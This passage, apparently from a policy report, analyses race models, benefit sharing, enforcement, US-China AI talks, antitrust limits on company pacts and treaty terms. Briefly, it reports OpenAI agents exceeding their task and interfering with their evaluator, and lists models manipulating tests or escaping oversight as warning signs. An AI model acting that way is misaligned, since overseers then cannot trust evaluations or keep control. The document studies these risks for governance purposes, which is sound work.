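Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. Within it, each project rushes to deploy a system that it expects will leave it worse off. With I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 50 and no sharing, the region runs from 12.5 to 25. A worse disaster raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so the region widens.

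Sharing raises the lower limit faster than the upper one. In this example, the two meet at 37.5 and the region disappears when the loser gets a third of the prize. If the disaster were ten times as costly, the loser would need 48%. An equal split always works, because neither project then gains by going first. Like the 2013 model, Tan's formulas suggest that the loser's share has to be close to half when a disaster would be very costly.

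The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if this project waits. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way. But if the rival would also wait, as in a trust dilemma, waiting would reduce the danger for both, and the size of the disaster would matter again.

Tan also identifies a motive to go first that sharing the prize does not remove, which is that a project may believe it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and the rival's only 80%, then by its own estimate going first lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, however the two divide the profits. The worse the disaster would be, the stronger this motive becomes. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. If the leaders of rival companies each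 believe their own project is the safer one, they need an agreed safety standard, or evidence about each other's precautions, more than a share of each other's revenue.

Gan's model of three racing laboratories gives a rough idea of how much sharing the winnings would slow the race. In the model, one winner takes half of the industry's final value as a prize, and the laboratories hold the rest in equal shares. The takeoff then lasts about 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize were only a quarter of the total, with the rest still held equally, the takeoff would last about 29 months and the risk would be 49%. With no prize for speed, the takeoff would last 55 months and the risk would be 12%. (Gan calculates the middle case by making the contest half as decisive, which has the same effect in the model's equations as halving the prize.) These figures assume that the laboratories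 hurry mainly to win the prize. By the same logic, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 not to slow the race, because its audits don't reduce what each laboratory gains from speed.

Companies could also negotiate among themselves how to split the winnings. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) uses the same payoffs as Tan. It discusses deals in which laboratories share intellectual property and the gains from joint work, and check each other's compliance without a third-party arbiter. With few laboratories, it is easier to find partners and notice violations, but each deal still takes resources to arrange and verify.

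### What the leaders could offer other states

International proposals for sharing the benefits of AI mostly concern countries that are not close to the frontier. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe what leading states and companies could share with them:

| What to share | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Computing power, data, technical training | The recipient can use them to race |
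| Access to AI systems | Subsidised subscriptions, lower prices in poor countries, downloadable models | Misuse, or a supplier that later withdraws access |
| Money | Foreign aid, a global fund, dividends from AI companies, windfall pledges | Companies' duties to shareholders and voters' reluctance to pay |

Their report is mostly about development and self-determination, but they also consider how sharing would affect a race. A state that was credibly promised a share of the leader's wealth and technology might do better to cut its own AI programme and take the share than to gamble on winning. They caution that shared technology, like shared research, can instead help a lagging state catch up. Sharing money is less risky in this respect, though a government can spend it on chips.

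In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) ties the benefits to obligations. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and stop non-members from building high-risk systems. States that are not leading in AI could choose from subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity to run them, training and investment for their own industries, and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to advanced chips. The threat would be serious because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

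Such a package could stop careless projects from moving to countries with weak rules. Scholefield and colleagues rank benefit sharing and trade as the most promising incentives for signing a treaty. The package would do less about the race between the leading developers. O'Keefe builds the coalition around the United States and its democratic allies and leaves open whether China could join. A subsidised subscription, though valuable to a country with no AI industry, offers very little to a government that already has its own frontier companies and fears American power.

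Justen suggests offers that might interest such a government. The United States could provide narrow AI systems for defence against cyberattacks or biological weapons in exchange for credible commitments to stop high-risk development and not to steal American models. It could also give a rival a say in how American systems are tested and deployed. But these rewards can give a state a reason to start a threatening AI programme, because having one gives it more to bargain with.

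### A winner who will not pay

All these bargains depend on the winner keeping its promise after it wins. If advanced AI brings overwhelming power, the losers will have no court or army able to make the winner pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with windfall profits might be able to disrupt legal proceedings and renege. Justen makes the same point about states, and adds that other countries may refuse to deal with the United States even if they are wrong about how powerful it will become.

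Doubt about whether the winner will share the prize reduces safety during the race as well as payments after it. In the two-team model with an enmity of 1, a promise to share a third of the prize lowers the average catastrophe probability from 67% to 42%. If both teams think the winner has only a 50% chance of paying, the probability falls only to 59%. If they think the chance is 10%, it falls only to 65%.

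Promises have also weakened without anyone gaining overwhelming power. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns and promised profits above the cap to its non-profit parent, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it was planning to move away from this structure to attract investors. A windfall treaty would also require countries to give far more than the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income, which Dennis and colleagues note only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded in 2023.

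Some powerful states have shared their wealth voluntarily. Justen points to the Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. However, this aid strengthened American alliances and created markets for American goods, so it is weaker evidence that a winner would pay the rival it had just beaten.

#### Paying early

The leader could start sharing benefits before it becomes too powerful for anyone to enforce its promises. Justen proposes doing this in small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States stopped providing benefits. This works only while China could still catch up. Cash instalments to a follower fail for the same reason, because the leader can stop paying once the follower is too far behind.

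The leader could leave a deposit with a neutral party, to be forfeited if the leader broke its promise. Enforcement would then not depend on a follower that can still race. But the deposit has to be worth more to the winner than the payment it secures, so a project that will owe a third of the prize would have to deposit something worth more than a third of the prize before winning it. Even a very rich company could not do this if the prize were a large part of the world economy. A winner that could seize the deposit would also not be deterred by the threat of losing it.

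#### Cross-ownership

Rival companies could instead own part of each other from the start. If each of two companies held a third of the other's shares, the loser would own a third of the winner without relying on a later donation. By the same arithmetic as before, this would cut an enmity of 1 to 0.5. Governments could do something similar through a fund that bought shares in AI companies and distributed the dividends internationally, an option Dennis and colleagues discuss.

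Cross-ownership looks more useful between companies in one country than between hostile states, partly because shares are only as secure as the law that protects them. An American company could reasonably expect an American court to enforce its stake in a competitor, but a Chinese state fund could not be so confident about a stake in OpenAI, because the US government could freeze or confiscate it in a crisis. Shares would also give China little protection against military use of OpenAI's models.

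#### Access that the winner cannot withdraw

Technical access has a similar problem. If a country uses a model on American servers, the United States can cut it off at any time. If the country receives the model's weights and enough chips to run it, it can keep using the model whatever the United States does. That independence reassures the recipient, but O'Keefe warns against this kind of benefit because the recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights.

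The leader could reduce this conflict by handing over systems mainly useful for defence, or models a generation or more behind its best. These would be safer to give away, but a permanent copy of an old model might offer little protection against a much stronger new one. Justen also suggests that the leader could build a system that refuses commands that would threaten other states. The other states would need proof that the refusals worked and that the leader could not get around them by retraining the system or building another, and current methods cannot provide that proof.

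#### Shared control before anyone wins

The remaining option is to prevent any party from reaching overwhelming power alone. Rivals could agree that nobody may train or deploy a system above a certain level without the others' consent, and enforce this with chips that need several governments' approval to run such jobs. Each government could then block a rival before it became overwhelmingly powerful, instead of relying on a promise it might be unable to enforce later. A joint laboratory would go further by putting the most advanced system under common ownership.

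Even with vetoes, other states would sometimes still have to rely on the winner's promise. A government with the chips on its own territory might break the locks or start a secret project, so the others would still need inspections and time to respond. Vetoes could also block useful systems, and states could use them to extract concessions in unrelated disputes. But a veto, unlike a share of future profits, would address what a losing state probably fears most.

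An agreement to share the winnings is best negotiated before the parties know who will win. In Bova and colleagues' model, firms with equal chances will pledge the whole prize for safety, while a firm that knows it is far ahead would rather keep it. The United States already believes it leads, so it may want more in return for a veto than it would have when the outcome was less clear.

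## Bringing rivals in and holding them to the terms

A veto or a share of the profits binds only the parties that have signed. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, one capable outsider can undo most of what the others agree to. Suppose three projects have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7, with enmity at 0.8, and the top two sign a treaty that requires full precautions. If the third stays out, it can win by setting its safety level just under 0.7.

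| What the three projects do | Winner | Catastrophe probability | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | Leader | 87.5% | 0.125 |
| The top two comply, the third stays out | Outsider | 30% | 0.14 |
| The leader breaks the treaty to stay ahead of the outsider | Leader | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| All three comply | Leader | 0% | 1 |

The treaty greatly lowers the risk even with one project outside it, but the leader does better by breaking it, and doing so doubles the risk. In this model, an outsider is harmless only if it trails the leader by at least 0.8, the level of enmity assumed here. A treaty therefore needs to include every project closer to the leader than that, and can leave out the rest until they come within that distance.

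A treaty can protect its first signatories by taking effect only once every necessary party has joined, as Bova and colleagues' windfall clause does. But this lets any one of those parties block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named states to ratify it and has never taken effect.

Departure is a similar problem. A notice period gives the other parties time to react, but only if the departing party keeps to the limits and admits inspectors until the period ends. A notice period does not give anyone a reason to stay, so a treaty also needs penalties for leaving or breaking the rules, or rewards for keeping them.

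### Punishing unsafe projects and rewarding safe ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) ask whether competitors could enforce safety on each other in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. They use evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when players copy whoever is doing well. Teams meet in pairs and race over many rounds. Each round, a safe team gives up some payoff and advances one step, while an unsafe team gives up nothing and advances s steps. The first to finish takes a large prize. A team that never takes precautions has a probability r (pᵣ in the paper) of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

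When the prize dwarfs all other gains, two thresholds decide the outcome. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast as two safe ones and keep their winnings with probability 1 − r, so they do better than two safe teams if

s(1 − r) > 1, or r < 1 − 1/s.

However, carelessness can spread even when it leaves everyone worse off, because an unsafe team always beats a safe one. It wins the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe team. A safe team wins half against its own kind and nothing against an unsafe team. Safety spreads only if 0.5 is greater than 1.5 × s(1 − r), which means

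r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams are twice as fast, these thresholds are 50% and 83%. Below 50%, all the teams in the model are better off ignoring safety. Above 83%, ignoring safety is so risky that teams choose to be safe on their own. In between, all the teams would be better off if everyone were safe, but they copy the unsafe ones.

When the winner takes everything, retaliating by racing does not help, and safe teams have to slow the offender down instead. Han and colleagues tested a strategy that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, and found that it makes no difference. By the time such a team drops its precautions, its rival is already ahead and both are moving at the same speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to race can sustain an agreement because a firm that has fallen slightly behind still earns profits.

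In the model they can do so, at a cost to their own speed. They can also speed up other safe teams at a similar cost. For a long race in which unsafe teams are twice as fast, the paper's payoffs imply these thresholds:

| What safe teams do | Safety beats carelessness if the risk of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% |
| Punish unsafe rivals, which slows both sides by one step a round | 75% |
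| Punish unsafe rivals, which brings both sides to a halt | 50% |
| Reward each other, for a net gain of half a step a round | 75% |
| Reward each other, for a net gain of one step a round | 67% |

Punishment that halts both sides works in every case where teams would be better off developing AI safely. It deters because it is also ruinous for the team that uses it.

Punishment can suppress useful development when it slows the punisher only a little and the target a lot. Suppose it slows a safe team by 0.2 steps a round and an unsafe one by 1.5. The safe team then moves at 0.8 and the unsafe one at 0.5, so the safe team comes out ahead however small the risk of disaster. But if that risk is only 20%, two unsafe teams would have earned 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times as much as two safe ones. Rewards avoid this because they speed up safe teams instead of slowing unsafe ones.

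The warning about over-regulation applies better to ordinary products than to frontier AI, because a disaster in this model wipes out the careless team's winnings and harms nobody else. Few people would accept a 20% chance of a global catastrophe to get AI somewhat sooner. A sensible treaty would confine severe penalties to the most dangerous systems.

In the model, safe competitors do the punishing, and there is no regulator, court or inspectorate. Han and colleagues suggest that a safe team might report misconduct to the authorities or the media, refuse to collaborate, or reward others with knowledge or staff. They assume that teams see what a rival did in the previous round, and that only safe teams interfere with others, and only for good reasons, though they note that a competitor could use a cyberattack simply to get ahead.

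Leaving enforcement to competitors also invites free-riding. If a safe team accepts rewards but gives none, it moves faster than the team that rewards it, so rewarding tends to die out. Punishing is less fragile, but once every team is safe, teams willing to punish do no better than the others, and the willingness can gradually disappear unnoticed. A common fund or a public enforcer would avoid both problems. If a regulator bore the cost, it would only have to cut an unsafe team's speed from 2 to below 1 for safe teams to win.

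These results apply better to an industry with many companies than to a contest between two governments. The United States and China are not part of a large population whose members copy the most successful ones. No regulator has authority over them either, so each would have to punish the other itself.

### Pressure on China to sign

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Chips are the obvious target, although Washington could also threaten wider trade restrictions.

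Gan's agreement game, with its 36-month pause, shows how much the follower's place after the deal could matter. In the original version, each country expects half of the strategic control after either a pause or a race. Suppose that the deal would leave China with only 40%, but a race would still give it half. Its payoff from pausing falls from 2.5 to

0.9 × (1 + 1.6) − 0.2 = 2.14.

China then has more reason to cheat and will pay for less monitoring. The response window needed for cooperation rises from 6.9 months to 15.6, but the countries have only 12 months even on the first day. By the same formulas, a pause could begin only if China expected at least 43% of the control.

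If chip restrictions cut China's expected share after a race from half to 30%, its payoff from racing would fall from 1.0 to 0.52, making the 40% deal more attractive. The United States would pay for less monitoring because it would expect more from a race, but the window needed would still drop to just under ten months, allowing a pause to begin and last about seven months. These shares are invented, but they show how the United States could make a deal more appealing to China, either by threatening to make racing less attractive or by offering to make second place less permanent.

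A threat works only if China can avoid it by signing. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips in mid-November 2026, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, defending the restrictions. Bessent also wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If the restrictions are meant to keep China behind, Washington has little to offer in return for a signature, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place.

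The pressure may also weaken with time. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, Washington can bargain with chips for several years, but each new restriction gives China another reason to develop its own faster.

China can apply pressure too. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. ABC News reports that this cut supplies to the United States and other countries. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A threat over AI could therefore set off a wider trade dispute. If the threat failed to produce a deal, the added hostility could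 also make the race more dangerous.

### The case against safety treaties

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, have the opposite concern, that binding limits would let others catch up with or overtake the United States, which they want to keep its lead. They welcome dialogue on safety but think it would be foolish for the United States to bind itself. They believe that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that a treaty will never bind illiberal governments.

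They also say that the words such a treaty would use have no agreed meaning. People within a single country disagree about what an "aligned" model looks like, so countries with different political systems are even less likely to agree. Nuclear treaties, by contrast, had a clear aim and covered materials that were scarce, expensive and hard to move. Checking an AI system would require access to models, data and code, and companies had already refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access.

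The objection about definitions is strong against a treaty that requires AI to be safe or fair. A limit on training computation does not depend on a shared idea of alignment, though hidden chips are still a problem. The objection about access has also weakened since January 2025, because Anthropic now gives outside evaluators some of its internal data. It still partly holds, because Anthropic makes redactions and a Chinese inspector would be less welcome than an American one.

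The argument about the American lead is harder to answer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows to a safe pace lets its rival catch up. McBride and Thierer object to that result, while Goldstein and Salib accept that China won't sign without some prospect of it. A deal is possible only if there is a division of the gains that both China and the United States prefer to a race. In Gan's game, the range of such divisions is wide because a deal spares both countries much of the danger. McBride and Thierer see a narrow range because they doubt the danger, citing research suggesting that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. If a race is not very dangerous, the leader has little to gain by sharing its position.

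### Warning signs instead of trust

Shlomit Wagman has chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) agrees that the two governments do not trust each other, but thinks a pact can work if it covers only catastrophes that neither side wants, such as losing control of systems that copy themselves or escape oversight. The parties would agree in advance on signs that dangerous abilities were arriving faster than safeguards, and would slow or pause specified work when those signs appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent limit on the speed of development.

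The signs could include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- increasingly skilful attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual jumps in the use of chips
- development methods that leave people less able to see what a system is doing.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Cheating has to be easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying is the better choice, as in Gan's game.

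Like the conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues, a pact of this kind would reward safety investment. It also wouldn't ask either government to slow down today. But most of the signs are visible only inside a laboratory. Outsiders could see a jump in chip use but would depend on the developer's own records to learn how much research its AI was doing.

The leader would usually reach a warning sign before anyone else. If only the project that reaches it has to stop, the follower can keep advancing until it catches up. China might like that, and it would partly meet Goldstein and Salib's condition, but McBride and Thierer would see it as a handicap on the United States. If every project has to stop, the gap stays the same size, but the follower is held back by a danger it did not create. The parties would have to settle this before any sign appeared, because afterwards each would know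 which rule favoured it.

### Third states and other outsiders

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out other countries that make chips, rent out computing power or have their own AI companies. On 24 November 2026, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) reported in a headline that the United States had put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on its export blacklist, and that one of them had links to Alibaba. A project that accepts limits at home could use such companies to train abroad, so the limits would have to apply wherever the project rents chips.

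Trade terms have brought outsiders into other treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. An AI treaty could similarly forbid its members to sell or rent advanced chips to projects in non-member states. This would work well only against countries that could not make such chips themselves. It would also need the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies are the hardest to replace in the supply chain.

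Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so even a project with modest resources outside the pact can start close to the best released models. It can then keep improving what it has downloaded while the members pause. A pact would therefore have to cover the release of model weights, or at least let its members resume work when an outsider came within an agreed distance.

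Most states could add little to the danger for now, but they have other reasons to want a place in an agreement. Subsidised access to AI might satisfy some of them. Others want a say in the rules, and China and the United States disagree about giving them one. China supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. A treaty between the two countries is easier to negotiate than a global one, but it would rely on pressure from them to make other states comply.

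### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents. Nothing they have announced limits how fast anyone may develop AI or sets a level of safety investment.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Xi made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists two results: a dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he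 wanted to preserve American leadership.

The channel is for events like one Wagman describes, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. A quick warning might help another country protect its networks or stop it from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the warning comes after the system has been built, so it does not make a careful project any less likely to fall behind.

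Public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state media, drew on conversations with people involved on the Chinese side to describe what the November round might settle. The two countries could define what counts as a serious risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and involve more countries. The post also called for consequences if a side failed to report, which would be the nearest thing to a penalty in the talks so far.

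Bessent's expectations were similar but more modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. Shared testing methods could make safety work slightly cheaper for everyone, but they would not oblige anyone to do more of it.

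No public account of the November round appears to have come out by early December. The round may have become part of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. The main AI result he reported from that meeting was the pledge on human involvement in military decisions, which concerns how armed forces use AI rather than how companies build it. In the commentary Caixin published five days after the meeting, Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue as due in November. He called the September agreement a good first step and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, a subject much closer to safety investment.

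Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but analysts do not expect much progress soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have also said AI is valuable for global competition.

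### Agreements between companies

Rival American companies could agree on safety terms without waiting for the Chinese government, but their agreement would be subject to antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, without weighing the reasons for them. A pact to delay the next generation of models looks like an agreement to restrict output. Customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

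Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they justified a joint slowdown by saying that racing is unsafe.

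A company may lawfully slow down alone, even if its rivals then do the same, and companies may jointly ask the government to regulate them. The legal risk comes from agreeing with each other to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and ABC News reports that Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Publicly promising to slow down if competitors did the same would be riskier than deciding separately, because a court might read the promise as an offer that the others accepted.

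Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The need for a waiver depends on the kind of term. Companies can already share many safety methods and develop common tests, because a 1984 law on cooperative research requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research instead of condemning it outright. A shared limit on the speed of development or an agreed release date is much harder to defend without official protection.

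Regulators have reason to keep any waiver narrow. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of delaying pollution controls through an agreement to share research on them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could likewise use safety talks to agree not to outspend one another on safety. A waiver could guard against this by allowing agreements that set minimum precautions, forbidding any that set a maximum, and requiring officials to be present at the talks.

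Legislation would avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every developer to wait before using a new model for research, as Amodei has proposed, the companies would not need an agreement among themselves. A voluntary pact with a waiver could start sooner, but any member could leave it, and it would not bind Chinese developers. An American waiver also would not protect the companies in the European Union, whose competition law covers agreements that affect its own market.

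## How the options could be compared

Nobody has ranked these terms on a common scale, partly because they act on different parts of the problem. A speed limit reduces what a project loses by being careful, while a share of the profits reduces what it loses by coming second. The terms also need different inspections and would meet resistance from different parties.

| Term | What it changes | What inspectors must verify | Who might refuse |
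|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on speed | Speed, and so the ground a careful project loses | Training runs and chips, including hidden ones | A leader that would lose its lead, or a follower that would stay second |
| Monitoring | Gain from cheating | That the declared chips are all the chips | Governments and companies with secrets to protect |
| Required safety spending | Cost of safety compared with rivals | That work labelled as safety research really is | A leader, because an equal floor slows it more |
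| Disclosure of capabilities | Knowledge of rivals | Unreleased models | A project with a hidden lead or a hidden weakness |
| Shared safety research | Cost of finding safety methods | Very little | A developer whose methods also improve performance |
| Discoveries in return for restraint | Follower's gain from racing | The follower's large training runs | A follower with a good chance of winning |
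| Joint laboratory | Number of rivals, and enmity | Chips outside the laboratory | A government that believes it is winning |
| Shared winnings | Enmity | Profits and payments | A project that expects to win |
| Vetoes over the most powerful systems | Fear of the winner, a large part of enmity | The locks on chips | The leader |
| Penalties and rewards | Gain from cheating | Breaches, to a standard that other parties accept | Whoever has to pay for them |

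A good term should make AI systems safer. Every party that must sign it should prefer it to racing, and no party should gain by breaking it. Many terms meet only some of these criteria. Rivals can easily agree to share safety methods, and such an agreement leaves little to cheat on, but they may respond by taking more risk. A minimum safety standard makes systems safer as long as everyone complies, but it gives the project that is behind a strong reason to cheat.

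Gan's agreement game covers the last two requirements by testing whether two countries would join a pause and whether either would break it. It assumes that a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe, so it doesn't test whether the pause makes anyone safer.

### A worked comparison of two terms

A small example, original to this report, shows how one calculation could include all three requirements. It uses the two-team model of Armstrong and colleagues, with the leader ahead by 0.2 and enmity at 0.8. One agreement term halves enmity, and the other sets a minimum safety level of 0.6.

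Without a treaty, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. Halving enmity to 0.4 raises this to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the treaty instead sets a safety floor of 0.6, the follower may not go below that level. The follower can win only if its safety level is more than 0.2 below the leader's, so the leader can choose 0.8 without giving the follower a lawful way to overtake.

A follower that undercuts a leader with safety level s expects s − D instead of (1 − e)s, where D is the lead and e is enmity. Its gain is therefore

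es − D.

With the floor alone, this is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.44. With both terms it is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.12.

| Terms | Winner's safety | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff if it complies | Follower's payoff if it undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Enmity halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Safety floor of 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

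Lower enmity gives the follower no reason to cheat but leaves a 50% chance of disaster. The floor cuts that chance to 20%, but the follower can nearly quadruple its payoff by secretly going just below it. The package keeps the higher level of safety and removes almost three-quarters of the gain from cheating.

The package still needs monitoring, but much less than the floor alone does. Suppose inspectors catch cheating with probability q before anyone finishes, and the teams then go back to racing, which is worth 0.05 to the follower. The expected value of cheating to the follower is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.05q. To deter the follower, q must be at least 80% with the floor alone, but only 22% with both terms. If enmity stayed halved after the treaty collapsed, the renewed race would be worth 0.3 to the follower, and q would have to be at least 40%.

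Treaty drafters can calculate such probabilities from inspection rates. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing a random sample, perhaps one in a thousand, of the security devices that would guard AI chips. They calculate that this would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. In the example, a 63% chance of discovery would protect the package but not the floor by itself.

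The leader may also have to give something up to lower enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. If the winner instead lowers it by paying the loser, it has to give up a quarter of the prize. The winner then keeps 0.75 and the loser's share is worth 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, which is 60% as much, so enmity is 0.4. The leader's payoff under the package falls from 0.8 to 0.6, still far above the 0.25 it gets by racing. The follower gets 0.36 by complying, and would get 0.45 by cheating if it also paid the loser's share. But a follower willing to break the floor might well refuse to pay. It would then get 0.6, and deterring it would take a 44% chance of discovery.

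The leader would do better with the floor alone if it could trust the follower to respect it, because the leader would keep the whole prize. But if the follower cheated, the leader would get only 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The leader should therefore prefer a reliable package unless it thinks the follower has at least a 71% chance of respecting the floor alone.

The example leaves out the cost of inspections, the danger from the losing project, any third project, and changes over time. It assumes that the teams know each other's capabilities and that inspectors can measure a safety level of 0.6, which nobody can do for a real system. The ranking also depends on how bad a disaster would be. If a disaster counted as −2.2 instead of 0, the follower would gain nothing by breaking the floor, but the leader could choose 0.8 without any treaty.

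### Rules that one country adopts while the other races

Gan compared a longer list of rules in the simulation behind the agreement game. The leader adopts each rule alone, while the follower keeps racing. The table gives the global probability of catastrophe, first if the first project to finish ends the danger from both, and then if both run to completion.

| The leader's rule | First arrival ends the danger | Both projects run to completion |
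|---|---|---|
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
| Pause for 12 months and give all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| No rule (full-speed race) | 80% | 99% |
| Lag on using new models for research | 87% | 97% |
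| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

Like the ceiling on risk, the lag fails because it slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff. It lowers the danger from the leader's own project from 75% to 68%, but when a follower is racing, it is worse than no rule. Under the ceiling, the follower gets to within a month and a half of catching a halted leader, and the follower's systems account for 47 percentage points of the global risk, compared with 13 in the full-speed race.

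Setting aside 5% for capability research and 25% for safety spreads the delay over the whole takeoff. The leader's part of the risk falls from 67 points to 11, while the follower's rises from 13 to 31. Part of the benefit comes from the extra safety research. If the leader keeps safety at its usual 5% and only cuts capability research, the risk is 57% at the best constant share Gan finds.

Amodei's proposed waiting period is broadly this kind of lag. Gan's result is a reason to want China to accept the same wait, but it does not show that the wait would be harmful if both countries observed it.

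The table covers domestic rules, so it cannot rank treaty terms directly. It does show how much damage a term might do if only one party kept it. A shared risk ceiling does badly on this measure, while a minimum share of computing power for safety research still does some good.

In the last column, where the leader's success does not end the danger from the follower, the 12-month pause drops from first place to third. The best rule in that case almost stops the leader's capability research, so the leader finishes barely ahead and has no time to respond to a surprise.

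Gan also tests that last case with the follower adopting half of the leader's progress in safety. In a full-speed race, this reduces the probability of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. If the leader pauses, the probability falls from 94% to 47%. If the leader puts 7.7% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety, it falls from 90% to 35%. Shared safety research and slower development therefore seem to reduce the risk much more together than separately. However, Gan fixes the follower's behaviour in advance, so the follower can't respond to better safety methods by taking more risk.

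### A review of governance forms

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare whole systems of governance by who enforces the rules and whether the rules apply to a technology's development, spread or use. Professional norms and national standards can help, but in their view neither can withstand a race in which cutting corners brings great wealth or military power. They consider four forms of governance between states potentially viable.

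| Form | Closest terms in a treaty | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation, with norms for the few who have the technology | Benefits or discoveries in return for restraint | Strong precedent and less intrusive inspection | The countries that have the technology can still race |
| Verifiable limits | Speed limits with monitoring | Covers the dangers of development itself | Very intrusive, with no clear precedent |
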